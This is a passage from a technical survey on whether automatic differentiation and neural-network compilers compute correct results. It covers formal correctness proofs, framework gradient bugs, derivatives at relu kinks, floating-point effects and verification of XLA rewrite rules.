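| y = v² | 49 | (2 · 7) · 3 = 42 | 1 |

Forward mode works down the table while the program runs. Reverse mode works up from the output after the program has finished. It still needs the value 7 then, so the framework saves that value in a record of operations and values called the tape.

If several operations use the same value, reverse mode adds up their contributions to its derivative. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries*, work through log(x₁ · x₂) + sin(x₁) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The logarithm contributes 1 to the derivative for x₁ and the sine contributes cos(1), or 0.54, so the total is 1.54.

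Finite differences estimate a derivative by running the program at two nearby points. For the function above, (f(2.01) − f(2))/0.01 gives 42.09. A smaller step makes the estimate more accurate until rounding error dominates. Each weight also needs its own run, so computing one gradient for the digit reader's 7,850 weights would take thousands of runs.

Symbolic differentiation instead turns the formula into a formula for its derivative, here 18x + 6. *Change actions* (2020) notes that the new formula is in general exponentially larger than the original. AD avoids both problems by computing only the derivative's value at one point, and that value is exact apart from rounding.

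For a program with n inputs and m outputs, forward mode needs n passes to compute all the derivatives, and reverse mode needs m. Training has many inputs, the weights, and one output, the loss. Forward mode would therefore need 7,850 passes to compute the digit reader's whole gradient, while reverse mode needs one backward pass, plus memory to store the tape.

### What a correctness theorem claims

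Let t be a program, ⟦t⟧ the mathematical function it computes (its meaning), and AD(t) the program that AD produces from it. AD is correct if

⟦AD(t)⟧ = D⟦t⟧

where D is the derivative from calculus. In words, the meaning of the transformed program equals the derivative of the meaning of the original.

The theorem does not establish that the original program is correct. The loss-averaging bug in Transformers and the broadcasting mistake that compares every prediction with every label both produce a wrong loss, and a verified AD system would correctly differentiate that wrong loss.

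Conal Elliott derives AD from its specification in *The simple essence of automatic differentiation* (2018). For a function f and an input a, the specification asks for two results: the value f(a), and the derivative of f at a as a linear map, which turns small changes in the input into changes in the output. For two functions in sequence, the chain rule gives

D(g ∘ f)(a) = Dg(f(a)) ∘ Df(a)

This equation gives an algorithm that runs f on a to get a value b and a linear map F, runs g on b to get a value c and a linear map G, and returns c with G ∘ F. Since the algorithm follows the chain rule, it is correct for a composed program whenever it is correct for the parts.

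*Category Theory in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the two modes of AD differ only in the order in which they compose the maps. The order doesn't affect the result, but it does affect the amount of computation. Suppose a network's last step has a 1-by-1,000 derivative matrix and the two steps before it have 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. Multiplying the matrices from the output end takes 2 million multiplications, while starting from the input end takes about a billion.

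### Programs with branches

Real programs also contain conditionals and loops. *A Simple Differentiable Programming Language* (Abadi and Plotkin, 2019) defines a small language with a built-in command for reverse-mode differentiation and gives the language two semantics, or definitions of what its programs mean. In the operational semantics, a machine executes the command by running the program, recording the elementary operations as a trace, and differentiating the trace. The denotational semantics assigns each program a mathematical function and interprets the command as the derivative from real analysis.

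The trace contains only the branch that the program took. Consider a program that returns (3x + 1)² if x > 0 and returns 0 otherwise. At x = 2, the trace is the same three operations as before. It has the same derivative as the whole program there, because all points close to 2 take the same branch. At x = 0, the program has no derivative, because its output jumps from 0 to just above 1.

Abadi and Plotkin handle branch points with partial functions, which need not have a value everywhere. In their semantics the comparison x > 0 has no result at x = 0, so the program has no value there. They prove that their operational and denotational semantics coincide, so the computed derivative is the true one wherever the program has a value. A real computer does return something at x = 0, and their theorem doesn't cover that case.

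### Programs that pass functions around

Huot, Staton and Vákár (2020), in *Correctness of Automatic Differentiation via Diffeologies and Categorical Gluing*, prove forward mode correct for programs that use functions as values. Their version of AD replaces each number by a pair, the number and its derivative. A constant c becomes (c, 0), and the rules for addition and multiplication are

(p, p′) + (q, q′) = (p + q, p′ + q′)

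(p, p′) · (q, q′) = (p · q, p · q′ + p′ · q)

To differentiate f at 2, we start from (2, 1), because the derivative of x with respect to itself is 1. Multiplying by (3, 0) gives (6, 3), adding (1, 0) gives (7, 3), and multiplying (7, 3) by itself gives (49, 42).

For a program that only does arithmetic on numbers, a short induction proves this method correct. If p′ and q′ are the right derivatives of two smaller expressions, then the second entry of their product is right by the product rule, and the second entry of their sum is right by the sum rule. Every larger expression is built from smaller ones, so the method computes the right derivative for all of them.

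The induction fails when a program passes functions as arguments. Huot and colleagues build a neural network from a function called layer, which takes a function for one neuron and applies it with many sets of weights. Standard calculus doesn't define a derivative for layer because its input is a function. The induction hypothesis, that the second entry is the derivative of the first, therefore has no meaning for layer.

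They replace that claim with a logical relation between original and transformed values, defined separately for each type. All values may vary smoothly with a real number s.

- A number f(s) is related to the pair (f(s), f′(s)).
- Two tuples are related if their entries are.
- A function F is related to a function G if F and G turn related arguments into related results.

The central lemma is that every program is related to its transformed version. The proof is by induction on how the program is built. For example, the function twice(h)(x) = h(h(x)) contains no arithmetic, so AD leaves it unchanged. If h is related to its transformed version ĥ and x is related to x̂, then the rule for functions relates h(x) to ĥ(x̂), and applying the rule again relates h(h(x)) to ĥ(ĥ(x̂)). For a program that takes and returns numbers, the relation means that the second entry is the derivative, which is the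 original theorem.

The lemma also requires a mathematical meaning for functions as values, and Euclidean space can't provide one. Polynomials with d coefficients form a d-dimensional family, so a space of all functions would have to contain such families for every d, which no finite-dimensional space can. Huot and colleagues instead use diffeological spaces, where a function counts as smooth if it maps smoothly varying inputs to smoothly varying outputs.

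The theorem requires every elementary operation to be smooth, which rules out relu, and to come with a correct derivative. It covers forward mode, whereas training uses reverse mode. The paper does sketch an extension to another method. *Freely Generated Categorical Structures and Automatic Differentiation* (2026), a doctoral thesis, includes logical-relations proofs for both modes in languages with recursive types.

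### Proofs that a computer has checked

Certigrad, which Selsam and colleagues wrote in Lean, comes with a machine-checked proof for networks that make random choices. For example, suppose a program draws z from a bell curve with mean θ and variance 1, and its cost is z². The average cost is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ. If the code treats the drawn z as a fixed number, its gradient is always 0. If it writes z as θ + ε, where ε is a draw with mean 0, its gradient is 2(θ + ε), which averages 2θ. In symbols, Certigrad's theorem for a network g is

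average of bprop(g, θ, X) = ∇ (average of cost(g, X))

Here bprop is Certigrad's backward pass, X stands for the values computed in one run, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Selsam and colleagues also proved that a program can always rewrite z in this way without changing the average cost.

They began the proof with a bprop that returned zero, and used the steps that failed to work out what it should return. They then wrote a faster version that reuses intermediate results. When they tried to prove it equal to the slow one, they found two mistakes, although the code was short. Failed steps also revealed conditions missing from the theorem, such as the requirement that the necessary derivatives exist for all random draws. A separate program checks these conditions for a given network.

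The proof takes the standard facts of calculus as axioms, which is risky because one false axiom makes everything provable. Selsam and colleagues point out that x/x = 1, without the condition x ≠ 0, implies 0 = 1. Their first axioms left out conditions on integrals. Correcting the axioms added two conditions to the theorem but required no change to the code.

Selsam and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images (here MNIST digits) into a short random code and reconstructs them, on both Certigrad and TensorFlow. The loss fell equally fast on both, and each pass through the data took 7% longer on Certigrad. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but the running system uses floating-point numbers and relies on the Eigen library for matrix operations, which the team didn't verify. Selsam and colleagues regard rounding as a separate, well-understood problem.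 The main theorem also covers only the gradient, so it doesn't rule out an error in the rule that updates the weights.

Later systems can take their calculus from Mathlib, a large Lean library that proves it from basic principles. TorchLean's theorem, from George and colleagues, covers reverse mode on any graph of operations, provided that each operation's own derivative rule is correct. The proof has two stages. For a small change δ in the inputs, let J(δ) be the change in the outputs that forward mode computes. For a list s of weights on the outputs, let R(s) be what the backward pass returns. The first stage proves, one operation at a time, that

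J(δ) · s = δ · R(s)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. For the logarithm and sine example, J(δ) is 1.54δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ and R(1) is (1.54, 0.5), so both sides agree. The second stage proves that J is the true derivative, which makes R(s) the true gradient.

George and colleagues have proved the differentiation rules correct for a few dozen operations, including matrix products, convolution, softmax and basic attention. For relu and the logarithm, the proof applies only at points where a derivative exists. The theorem assumes real arithmetic and doesn't yet cover pooling or the masked decoder blocks that make up a GPT-style language model.

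Shahin (2026), in *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean*, proves each derivative correct instead of proving the method correct once. The tool searches Mathlib for rules that match a formula and returns the derivative, a condition on x under which it is valid, and a proof that Lean checks. It handled all 500 randomly generated test functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds.

The condition can be stricter than necessary. In Mathlib, 1/(x − x) is the constant 0 because division by zero is defined as 0, but the tool still requires x − x ≠ 0. No x satisfies this, so the proof is valid but useless. One of the 500 test functions had the same problem. The tool handles only functions of one variable, so it can't yet differentiate a network, and Shahin leaves floating-point error to future work.

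### Bugs in the frameworks people use

In 2022 Yang, Tu and colleagues tested the gradient code of PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and OneFlow with ∇Fuzz, which applies differential testing to one library function at a time. It compares the function's outputs with and without AD, and its gradients from reverse mode, forward mode and finite differences. If these all agree, ∇Fuzz repeats the test on the gradient function to check second derivatives.

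The tool found 173 bugs. Developers confirmed 144 of them and had fixed 38 by publication. Of the confirmed bugs, 107 were in AD: 46 in reverse mode only, 14 in forward mode only and 47 in both. Four more were in the libraries' finite-difference tools, which developers use to check gradients.

| Function | Result with reverse mode | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's trace, which adds up a matrix's diagonal, on a 4-by-2 matrix | Gradient of 1 for three entries | Gradient of 1 for two entries |
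| PyTorch's hardshrink, which sets values of size λ or less to 0, with x = 0 and λ = 0 | Gradient of 0 | Gradient of 1 |
| JAX's pow, aᵇ, at a = 2 and b = 0 | One mixed second derivative is 2 | 0.5 |
| JAX's dynamic_index_in_dim, with an index out of range | Output of 4 | Output of 1, as without AD |

The hardshrink bug shows why the tool needs finite differences. With λ = 0 the function returns x unchanged, so its gradient is 1 everywhere. Forward and reverse mode both returned 0, so a test that only compared them would have passed.

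The gradient bugs came from incorrect rules for elementary operations, so they don't contradict the theorems, which assume those rules are correct. Suppose the rule for differentiating v² returned v instead of 2v. At x = 2, the backward pass for (3x + 1)² would then combine the derivatives correctly but return 21 instead of 42.

These counts don't show how often a typical user meets a wrong gradient, since many of the bugs appear only with unusual inputs. They also don't show how many bugs remain, because the tests ran only about a quarter of PyTorch's C++ code and called functions one at a time. About a fifth of the tool's reports were false alarms, even after it filtered out points without a derivative and conversions between number formats.

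Developers rejected six reports. In one, forward and reverse mode gave 0.375 and 0.34375 for the same derivative in JAX, because the input was in a 16-bit format. The developers said the discrepancy was worth accepting for the speed. Theorems about real numbers don't account for this discrepancy, because the two modes always agree in exact arithmetic.

### Overwritten arrays and hand-written rules

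The languages in these proofs don't let a program overwrite a value, but PyTorch programs overwrite tensors all the time to save memory. This can corrupt the tape. The following script computes the example function and then sets the saved 7 to zero before the backward pass:

```python
x = torch.tensor(2.0, requires_grad=True)
v = 3 * x + 1
y = v ** 2
v.data.zero_()
y.backward()
```

The output y is still 49, but the gradient is 2 · 0 · 3 = 0 instead of 42, and PyTorch reports no error. PyTorch normally counts the changes to each saved tensor and stops if one has changed, but it doesn't count changes made through the .data attribute.

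TorchLean avoids the problem by defining every value in the graph exactly once. Some layers must keep a running state; batch normalization, for example, tracks the mean and variance of its inputs. TorchLean updates that state outside the graph, so the theorem doesn't cover the update.

The theorems also don't cover hand-written backward rules. PyTorch and JAX let programmers attach their own backward function to a computation, usually for speed or numerical stability. The framework calls this function without checking that it matches the forward computation. Fast attention routines for graphics cards often work this way. George and colleagues prove that the mathematical description of one such routine equals ordinary attention, but they only assume that the graphics-card code matches the description.

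PyTorch's gradcheck function compares a hand-written gradient rule with finite differences on a small input. This catches large errors, such as a missing factor of 2, but only at the inputs tried.

Some hand-written backward rules deliberately compute something other than the derivative. For example, the derivative of rounding is 0 almost everywhere, which would stop training in a network whose weights a chip will round to a few bits. Engineers often write a rule that passes the gradient through the rounding step unchanged. This rule doesn't satisfy the correctness theorem, so a proof about it would need a different specification.

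## What does automatic differentiation return where no derivative exists?

The correctness proofs for automatic differentiation (AD) require every elementary operation to have a derivative at the point where it is evaluated. Relu has none at 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. A framework still has to return some number c there, and PyTorch and TensorFlow use c = 0. For relu alone, there is no correct value to compare c with. But a program that evaluates relu at 0 can still compute a function that has a derivative at that input, and AD can then return the wrong value.

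### Equal functions, different derivatives

With a = 1 and b = −1, the toy network h(x) = a·relu(x) + b·relu(−x) computes x, so its derivative at 0 is 1. If AD uses c as the derivative of relu at 0, it gets c from the first term and b · c · (−1) = c from the second. The sum, 2c, is correct only if c = 1/2. With the usual c = 0, AD returns 0. In a larger network, x would be the output of an earlier layer, and the backward pass would multiply that layer's gradients by this 0.

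Setting c = 1/2 doesn't solve the problem, as Kakade and Lee (2018) show in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*. Since relu(x) is never negative, relu(relu(x)) equals relu(x), but AD computes the derivative of relu(relu(x)) at 0 as c². If a programmer writes the toy network with this doubled relu in the first term, AD returns c² + c, which equals 1 only for c = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. So no value of c gives the correct derivative for both programs.

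Conditionals cause the same error without any relu. *Automatic Differentiation in PCF* (Mazza and Pagani, 2020) gives the example of a program that returns 0 if x = 0 and returns x otherwise. The program computes x for every input, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but at x = 0 AD differentiates the constant branch and returns 0. The example is contrived, but programmers write similar code to avoid dividing by zero. The function (eˣ − 1)/x approaches 1 as x approaches 0, so a programmer might return 1 when x = 0 and use the formula elsewhere. The resulting function is smooth and has derivative 1/2 at 0, but AD returns 0 there.

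| Program | What it computes | AD at 0, for any c | AD at 0, with c = 0 | True derivative at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu(x) − relu(−x) | x | 2c | 0 | 1 |
| relu(relu(x)) − relu(−x) | x | c² + c | 0 | 1 |
| relu(−x) + x − relu(x) | 0 | 1 − 2c | 1 | 0 |
| 0 if x = 0, otherwise x | x | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| relu(x) − ½·relu(−x) | A line with a kink at 0 | 3c/2 | 0 | None |

The third program, zero, comes from *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2020) and returns 0 for every input. The program x − zero(x) therefore computes x, but AD gives its derivative at x = 0 as 1 − 1 = 0. Gradient descent that landed exactly there would stop, although the function has slope 1 everywhere. Bolte and Pauwels call such a point an artificial critical point. They also prove that no nontrivial rule for differentiating functions can account for everything AD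 returns, because the result depends on how the program is written.

### Choosing a value at a kink

The last program in the table has slope 1/2 to the left of 0 and slope 1 to the right, so it has no derivative at 0, but any number from 1/2 to 1 would be a reasonable answer. The Clarke subdifferential generalizes this idea. It contains the limits of the function's gradients at nearby points as they approach the given point, and all weighted averages of those limits. For relu at 0, it is the interval [0, 1]. For the last program, AD returns 0, which is outside the Clarke subdifferential [1/2, 1], so the result is wrong even by this looser standard.

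AD can return a value outside the Clarke subdifferential, which has only a weak chain rule. In the toy network, each relu allows any slope from 0 to 1, so their combined slope can be anything from 0 to 2, while the Clarke subdifferential of the whole function contains only 1. The combined set always includes the correct values, but AD may return an incorrect one from it. According to *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025), this can happen even when only one component has a kink.

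Kakade and Lee repair AD by making it choose slopes consistently at kinks. Their algorithm draws a random direction v and, at every kink, uses the slope the function would have if the input moved a tiny distance along v. Consider the toy network relu(x) − relu(−x) at x = 0. If v points right, relu(x) gets slope 1 and relu(−x) gets slope 0, so the total is 1. If v points left, relu(x) gets slope 0 and relu(−x) gets slope 1. The second term then contributes (−1) · 1 · (−1) = 1, so the total is again 1.

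"Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferential Calculus for Qualified Programs" (Kakade and Lee, 2018) gives a randomized algorithm that returns an element of the Clarke subdifferential with probability one. It takes at most six times as long as running the program, compared with a factor of five for ordinary AD on smooth arithmetic programs. The proof assumes that first derivatives determine which branch each library function takes when its input moves slightly in a randomly chosen direction. A relu that tests whether x ≥ 0 satisfies this assumption. A relu that tests whether x³ ≥ 0 computes the same function but violates it, because the derivative of x³ is 0 at x = 0 and so doesn't determine the branch. Existing frameworks don't use this algorithm, so the theorem doesn't apply to the values they return.

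*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, credits him with an earlier solution, the lexicographic derivative. It obeys an exact chain rule for all programs that combine smooth functions with max, min and absolute values. The survey reports that forward and reverse passes both compute it correctly. Kakade and Lee were less optimistic, because the computation it requires often grows with the number of inputs. In 2020, Bolte and Pauwels knew only of forward-mode algorithms for it.

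### Almost everywhere

Other researchers accept that AD makes mistakes and ask how many inputs those mistakes affect. A set of inputs has measure zero if boxes of arbitrarily small total volume can cover it, as is true of a point on a line or a line in a plane. A number drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of landing in such a set.

Mazza and Pagani study PCF, a small programming language with recursion, conditionals and functions as values. They call an input stable if all sufficiently close inputs follow the same path through the program. Near a stable input, the program behaves like one without branches, so existing correctness proofs for such programs apply. They prove that AD is correct at every stable input where the derivative exists, and that the unstable inputs have measure zero. AD can still fail at infinitely many inputs. For a program that returns 0 if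 x·y = 0 and x·y otherwise, it gives the wrong gradient at every point on both axes except the origin.

A proof that AD is correct can't ignore kinks just because they are rare, since a program can send every input to one. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee et al., 2020) shows this with f(x) = 1/2 for every x and g(y) = relu(y − 1/2) + 1/2. The function g has only one kink, but f sends every input to it. AD still returns the correct derivative of g(f(x)) in this case, because it multiplies c, the value assigned at the kink, by f′(x) = 0. The paper also constructs continuous functions f and g, each with a derivative almost everywhere, for which AD is wrong on half of the inputs whatever value we assign where g has no derivative. On those inputs f has derivative 0, so the chain rule gives 0, but g(f(x)) has derivative 2.

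They therefore restrict attention to functions that are piecewise analytic under analytic partition, or PAP. An analytic function is one that equals its Taylor series near every point, such as a polynomial or an exponential. A function is PAP if:

- finitely or countably many pieces divide up its inputs
- finitely many inequalities on analytic functions mark out each piece
- on each piece the function agrees with an analytic function that extends beyond the piece's edges

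We get an intensional derivative by differentiating each piece's formula and using the result on the whole piece, including its edges. Relu has the formula x for x > 0 and 0 for x ≤ 0, so one of its intensional derivatives is 0 at x = 0. We could also make the point 0 its own piece with the formula 5x, which equals relu there, and get 5. Any number c is legitimate in the same way, using the formula cx, and so is the 0 that AD returns for the toy network.

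Intensional derivatives obey the chain rule at every input and equal the ordinary derivative except on a set of measure zero. Lee, Yu and colleagues conclude that if a framework's rule for each elementary operation is an intensional derivative, AD computes an intensional derivative of the whole program and so gives the correct derivative for almost all inputs. They know of no elementary operation in use that isn't PAP.

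The frameworks' rules don't always meet this condition, though. PyTorch and TensorFlow return infinity as the derivative of the square root at 0. For the program √(x · 0), which is always 0, AD multiplies that infinity by 0 and returns NaN for every x. Lee and colleagues point out that a rule returning 0 there would be an intensional derivative, and AD would then return the correct derivative, 0.

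### What gradient descent needs

A gradient that is right almost everywhere may still mislead training if gradient descent is drawn to the exceptional points. Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, address this with a different kind of generalized derivative. Let D assign to each point x a set D(x) of vectors. Apart from some technical conditions, D is a conservative field for a function f if, along every path x(t),

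d/dt f(x(t)) = v · x′(t) for every v in D(x(t)), at almost every time t

The toy network shows why the definition allows AD's mistake. Take D(x) = {1} for x ≠ 0 and D(0) = {0, 1}, which adds AD's wrong answer to the right one. A path that moves through 0 is there for only an instant, and the equation need not hold at single instants. A path that stays at 0 has x′(t) = 0, so both sides of the equation are 0 for either v in D(0).

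Bolte and Pauwels prove that a conservative field contains only the true gradient at almost every point. They also prove that if each elementary function has a conservative field, the possible outputs of backpropagation for the whole program also form a conservative field. *Nonsmooth Optimization via Orthogonalized Momentum* (2026) applies this to convolutional networks and transformers.

The definition also explains why the loss falls. Suppose the weights move continuously against AD's output, so that x′(t) = −v for some v in D(x(t)). Then the loss changes at the rate v · (−v) = −‖v‖², which is never positive, even if v is sometimes not a true gradient. Stochastic gradient descent with small steps approximately follows such a path. Bolte and Pauwels use conservative fields to prove that the loss converges when stochastic gradient descent uses the gradients that the libraries supply, though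 not necessarily to its lowest possible value.

"A Mathematical Model for Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning" (Bolte and Pauwels, 2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent from random initial weights avoids artificial critical points with probability one. The proof covers programs that combine arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and branches into a continuous function, and it assumes exact real arithmetic.

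### Finitely many numbers

A computer can store only finitely many numbers, and a finite set has measure zero. A theorem that holds almost everywhere therefore allows AD to be wrong at every input a computer can represent. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, construct such a program. A simpler version uses the function zero from the table and computes

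x − (zero(x − c₁) + zero(x − c₂) + …)

with one term for each machine number c₁, c₂ and so on. All these terms are 0, so the program computes x. But whichever machine number we choose for x, one term has the input 0, where AD gives its derivative as 1. The total is 1 − 1 = 0 for every input. In 32-bit arithmetic the program would have about four billion terms.

This program is contrived, so it leaves open whether an ordinary neural network could behave in a similar way. Lee, Park and Aiken show that the answer depends on bias terms. A bias is a weight that a layer adds to one neuron's input, like the 120 weights that the digit reader adds after its first multiplication. They prove that if every neuron has its own bias, AD returns the true gradient with respect to the weights at all real weights where that gradient exists.

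Suppose a neuron's input is exactly at relu's kink. A small change to its bias moves the input to either side without changing anything else in the layer. If the network's output responded to this neuron, the output's slope with respect to the bias would differ on the two sides, and the network would have no derivative there. So wherever the derivative does exist, the output doesn't respond to the neuron, and the backward pass multiplies c by 0.

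Adding biases p and q to the toy network gives relu(x + p) − relu(−x + q). When x, p and q are all 0, this function has no derivative with respect to p, since the slope is 0 for p < 0 and 1 for p > 0. AD returns 0 there as before, but here no true gradient exists. The 0 is still reasonable, because Lee and colleagues prove that for such networks AD always returns an element of the Clarke subdifferential if c is 0 or 1.

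They also bound how often the gradient fails to exist. If we fix all the other weights, at most one value of a neuron's bias puts its input exactly on a given kink. With |M| machine numbers, this happens for at most one in |M| weight settings, so the total share is at most

(number of kinks in the network) / |M|

The three-layer digit reader has 120 + 80 = 200 relus. With 32-bit weights, |M| is about 4.3 billion, so for a single image the gradient does not exist for at most one weight setting in 21 million. The bound grows in proportion to the number of images in the loss, reaching about 0.3% for all 60,000 training images. With 16-bit weights, the bound is already 0.3% for one image, and for the full dataset it exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative.

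The guarantee that AD is never wrong where a gradient exists requires a separate bias for each neuron and covers a loss on only one input at a time. A batch reuses each bias for every example, and convolutional layers share each bias among many outputs. For fully connected and convolutional layers without a bias for each neuron, AD can be wrong, though only for a similarly small share of weights. The proofs don't directly apply to max pooling or to connections that carry values around a relu, and they assume that AD itself makes no rounding errors.

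### Experiments on relu's derivative at 0

In exact arithmetic, if the initial weights and the step size are random, then with probability one the choice of c has no effect on training. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, tested this in PyTorch. They trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST digits, once with c = 0 and once with c = 1, using the same initial weights and the same batches. The weights were identical for 64 steps, then differed at step 65, and the gap kept growing. A second run with c = 0 matched the first exactly, so the choice of c caused the difference.

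At step 65, one neuron's input was exactly 0. In each batch, the neuron input closest to 0 was typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ in size. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so a sum of such numbers can easily round to exactly 0. In 64-bit arithmetic, the spacing is about 10⁻¹⁶, and the two runs stayed identical for many passes through the data.

Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and compared the gradients for c = 0 and c = 1 on all of MNIST.

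| | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight settings where at least one batch gives different gradients | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Share of all batches affected | 0.05% | 0.0002% | 0% |
| Median size of the difference in affected batches, as a multiple of the gradient's length | 117 | 25 | – |

The 0.0002% figure looks too low. If 40% of weight settings contain an affected batch, the average must be at least 0.4 affected batches per setting, but 0.0002% of even 60,000 batches is only 0.12. Affected batches are still clearly rare at 32 bits, but the gradient changes enormously when one occurs. Wider and deeper networks and larger datasets raised the share of affected weight settings at 16 and 32 bits, but it stayed at zero at 64 bits.

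Lee, Park and Aiken's bound is about 1% for this network with 32-bit weights and 60,000 images. The comparison with 40% is rough, because the bound counts all 32-bit numbers equally, while Bertoin and colleagues drew weights from a narrow range. But much of the gap probably comes from rounding inside the computation, which the bound leaves out.

The effect on trained models depends on the network. Bertoin and colleagues trained VGG11, an image classifier, ten times for each of several values of c on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs. Accuracy was highest around c = 0 and fell when c was above about 0.1 or below about −0.1. ResNet18, another image classifier, was very sensitive to c and could hardly be trained with c above 0.2. A fully connected network on MNIST was less sensitive than either.

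Batch normalization, which rescales each layer's values, removed the effect on accuracy for VGG11 and reduced it for ResNet18. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, also made VGG11 much less sensitive to c. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, batch normalization increased the share of weight settings where c matters, and Bertoin and colleagues could not explain why accuracy became less sensitive to c even so. Their results support the frameworks' choice of c = 0, at least for these networks.

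Max pooling keeps the largest value in each block. Two programs for the maximum can return the same output for every input and still have different derivatives under automatic differentiation (AD). *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) subtracts one such program from another, which always gives 0, and finds inputs where AD returns a nonzero derivative for the difference. It also reports that floating-point arithmetic can enlarge the set of inputs where this happens.

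*Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (2026) proves that a floating-point network can produce arbitrary output values together with arbitrary AD gradients. In exact arithmetic, by contrast, the result of a backward pass must be proportional to the gradient that enters it. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them.

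## Can the compilers that optimise networks be verified?

These compilers can be verified only in part so far. Researchers have proved correct about two-thirds of the algebraic rules in XLA, Google's network compiler, but most reported bugs are in rounding and chip-specific low-level code.

### From graph to machine code

A network compiler captures a program's tensor operations as a graph, rewrites the graph into a more efficient one, fuses groups of operations, and generates code for the device. A typical rewrite merges padding operations. If a program adds two rows of zeros to an image and then three more, the compiler can replace the two steps with one that adds five.

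Fusion combines operations to reduce reads and writes to main memory. The digit reader adds 120 weights to each row of numbers and then applies relu. Without fusion, the chip writes all the sums to main memory and reads them back for the relu. A fused loop does both steps on one small block at a time and keeps the sums in fast on-chip memory. In *XLA from the Trenches*, Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) call fusion the central optimisation for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. They sampled about 200,000 graphs from Google's production systems. More than 40% had over 10,000 operations, even counting each fused group as one, and a single group could contain as many as 5,900 operations.

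A compiler is correct for a program P if, for every input x and all weights θ,

compile(P)(x, θ) = P(x, θ)

The weights are usually just another input here, so a proof of this equation would hold for whatever values training produces. There are three ways to gain assurance of it:

- Proving the compiler establishes the equation for every program P in advance.
- Proving the rewrite rules establishes that each rule preserves the result wherever it applies.
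- Translation validation checks the equation for one program, after the compiler has processed it.

The first approach follows the example of CompCert, a C compiler whose developers used a proof assistant to show that its machine code behaves as the C source specifies. For tensors, the closest equivalent is ATL, a small research language with a verified compiler. XLA and PyTorch's torch.compile are much larger than ATL and change constantly as new chips and models arrive, and any change could require new proofs.

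### Proving rules for tensors of every shape

XLA's algebraic simplifier has 175 rewrite rules. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that proves such rules automatically. Each rule has to hold for tensors of every size and every rank (number of axes).

One example is a faulty rule that replaces one way of shrinking a tensor with another. The original program keeps the first half of each axis, rounded up, while the replacement keeps every second entry. Both then set to zero every entry whose index, counting from 0, is at least 1 on all axes. This makes the rule correct for lists but not for matrices. From the list (1, 2, 3), the original keeps (1, 2) and the replacement keeps (1, 3), and both end up as (1, 0). From a matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), the original produces the rows (1, 2) and (4, 0), while the replacement produces (1, 3) and (7,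 0).

TensorRight handles tensors of any size by treating a tensor as an unknown function from positions to values, and its dimensions as unknown whole numbers. An SMT solver can reason about both without fixing their values. Rank, the number of axes, needs a separate argument because each new axis adds variables to the formula.

The padding rule shows how that argument works. Let p and q be the amounts of padding, none of them negative, with one number per axis. At position a, the two versions give

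two paddings: Y[a − p − q] if a ≥ q and a − q ≥ p, otherwise 0

one padding: Y[a − p − q] if a ≥ p + q, otherwise 0

Here a ≥ q means a is at least q on every axis. The formulas use two different conditions, a ≥ q and a ≥ p + q.

Suppose the versions disagreed at some position in a tensor with five axes. A true condition holds on every axis, so it stays true if we delete some. A false condition fails on at least one axis, and it stays false as long as we keep that axis. We can therefore choose two axes to keep and delete the other three without changing either condition. We can also choose the values in the smaller tensor, so we copy the original value to the position that the formulas read. The versions still disagree, so if the rule has no counterexample with one or two axes, it has none with any number.

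A rule may also read several positions of the same tensor. If two positions hold different values, they must not merge when we delete axes, so each pair of positions can require one more axis. For a rule with m conditions that reads n positions of one tensor, it is enough to check ranks up to

k = m + n(n − 1)/2

and at least rank 1. For the padding rule, m = 2 and n = 1, so k = 2. When a rule treats some axes differently from others, TensorRight sorts them into groups, computes a bound for each group and checks every combination of ranks within the bounds.

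| Kind of rule | Rules in XLA | Expressed in TensorRight | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic on each entry | 56 | 46 | 45 |
| Exponentials, powers and similar functions | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums along an axis, including matrix products | 22 | 20 | 17 |
| Reshapes and other changes of layout | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Others, such as slicing and padding | 58 | 54 | 52 |
| Total | 175 | 121 | 115 |

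TensorRight proved 108 of the 115 rules in under a second each, and 110 needed only one bounded case. The best earlier automatic tool could express 18 of the 175 rules and checked them only for fixed sizes. TensorRight isn't quite automatic for sums, though, because the user has to supply hints and, for 4 of the 17 proved rules, finish the argument by hand.

The tool can also help developers extend a rule. One XLA rule merges padding into a convolution, an operation that slides a small table of weights across an image. The rule doesn't apply if the padding also puts zeros between neighboring entries. A comment in the source code reads "we cowardly refuse to think about it". Arora and colleagues worked out a general version that covers this case and proved it correct. For example, if the padding puts one zero between neighbors, they are 2 places apart. If the convolution's own settings then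 double all distances, they are 4 places apart, so the merged convolution should spread the original entries by a factor of 4.

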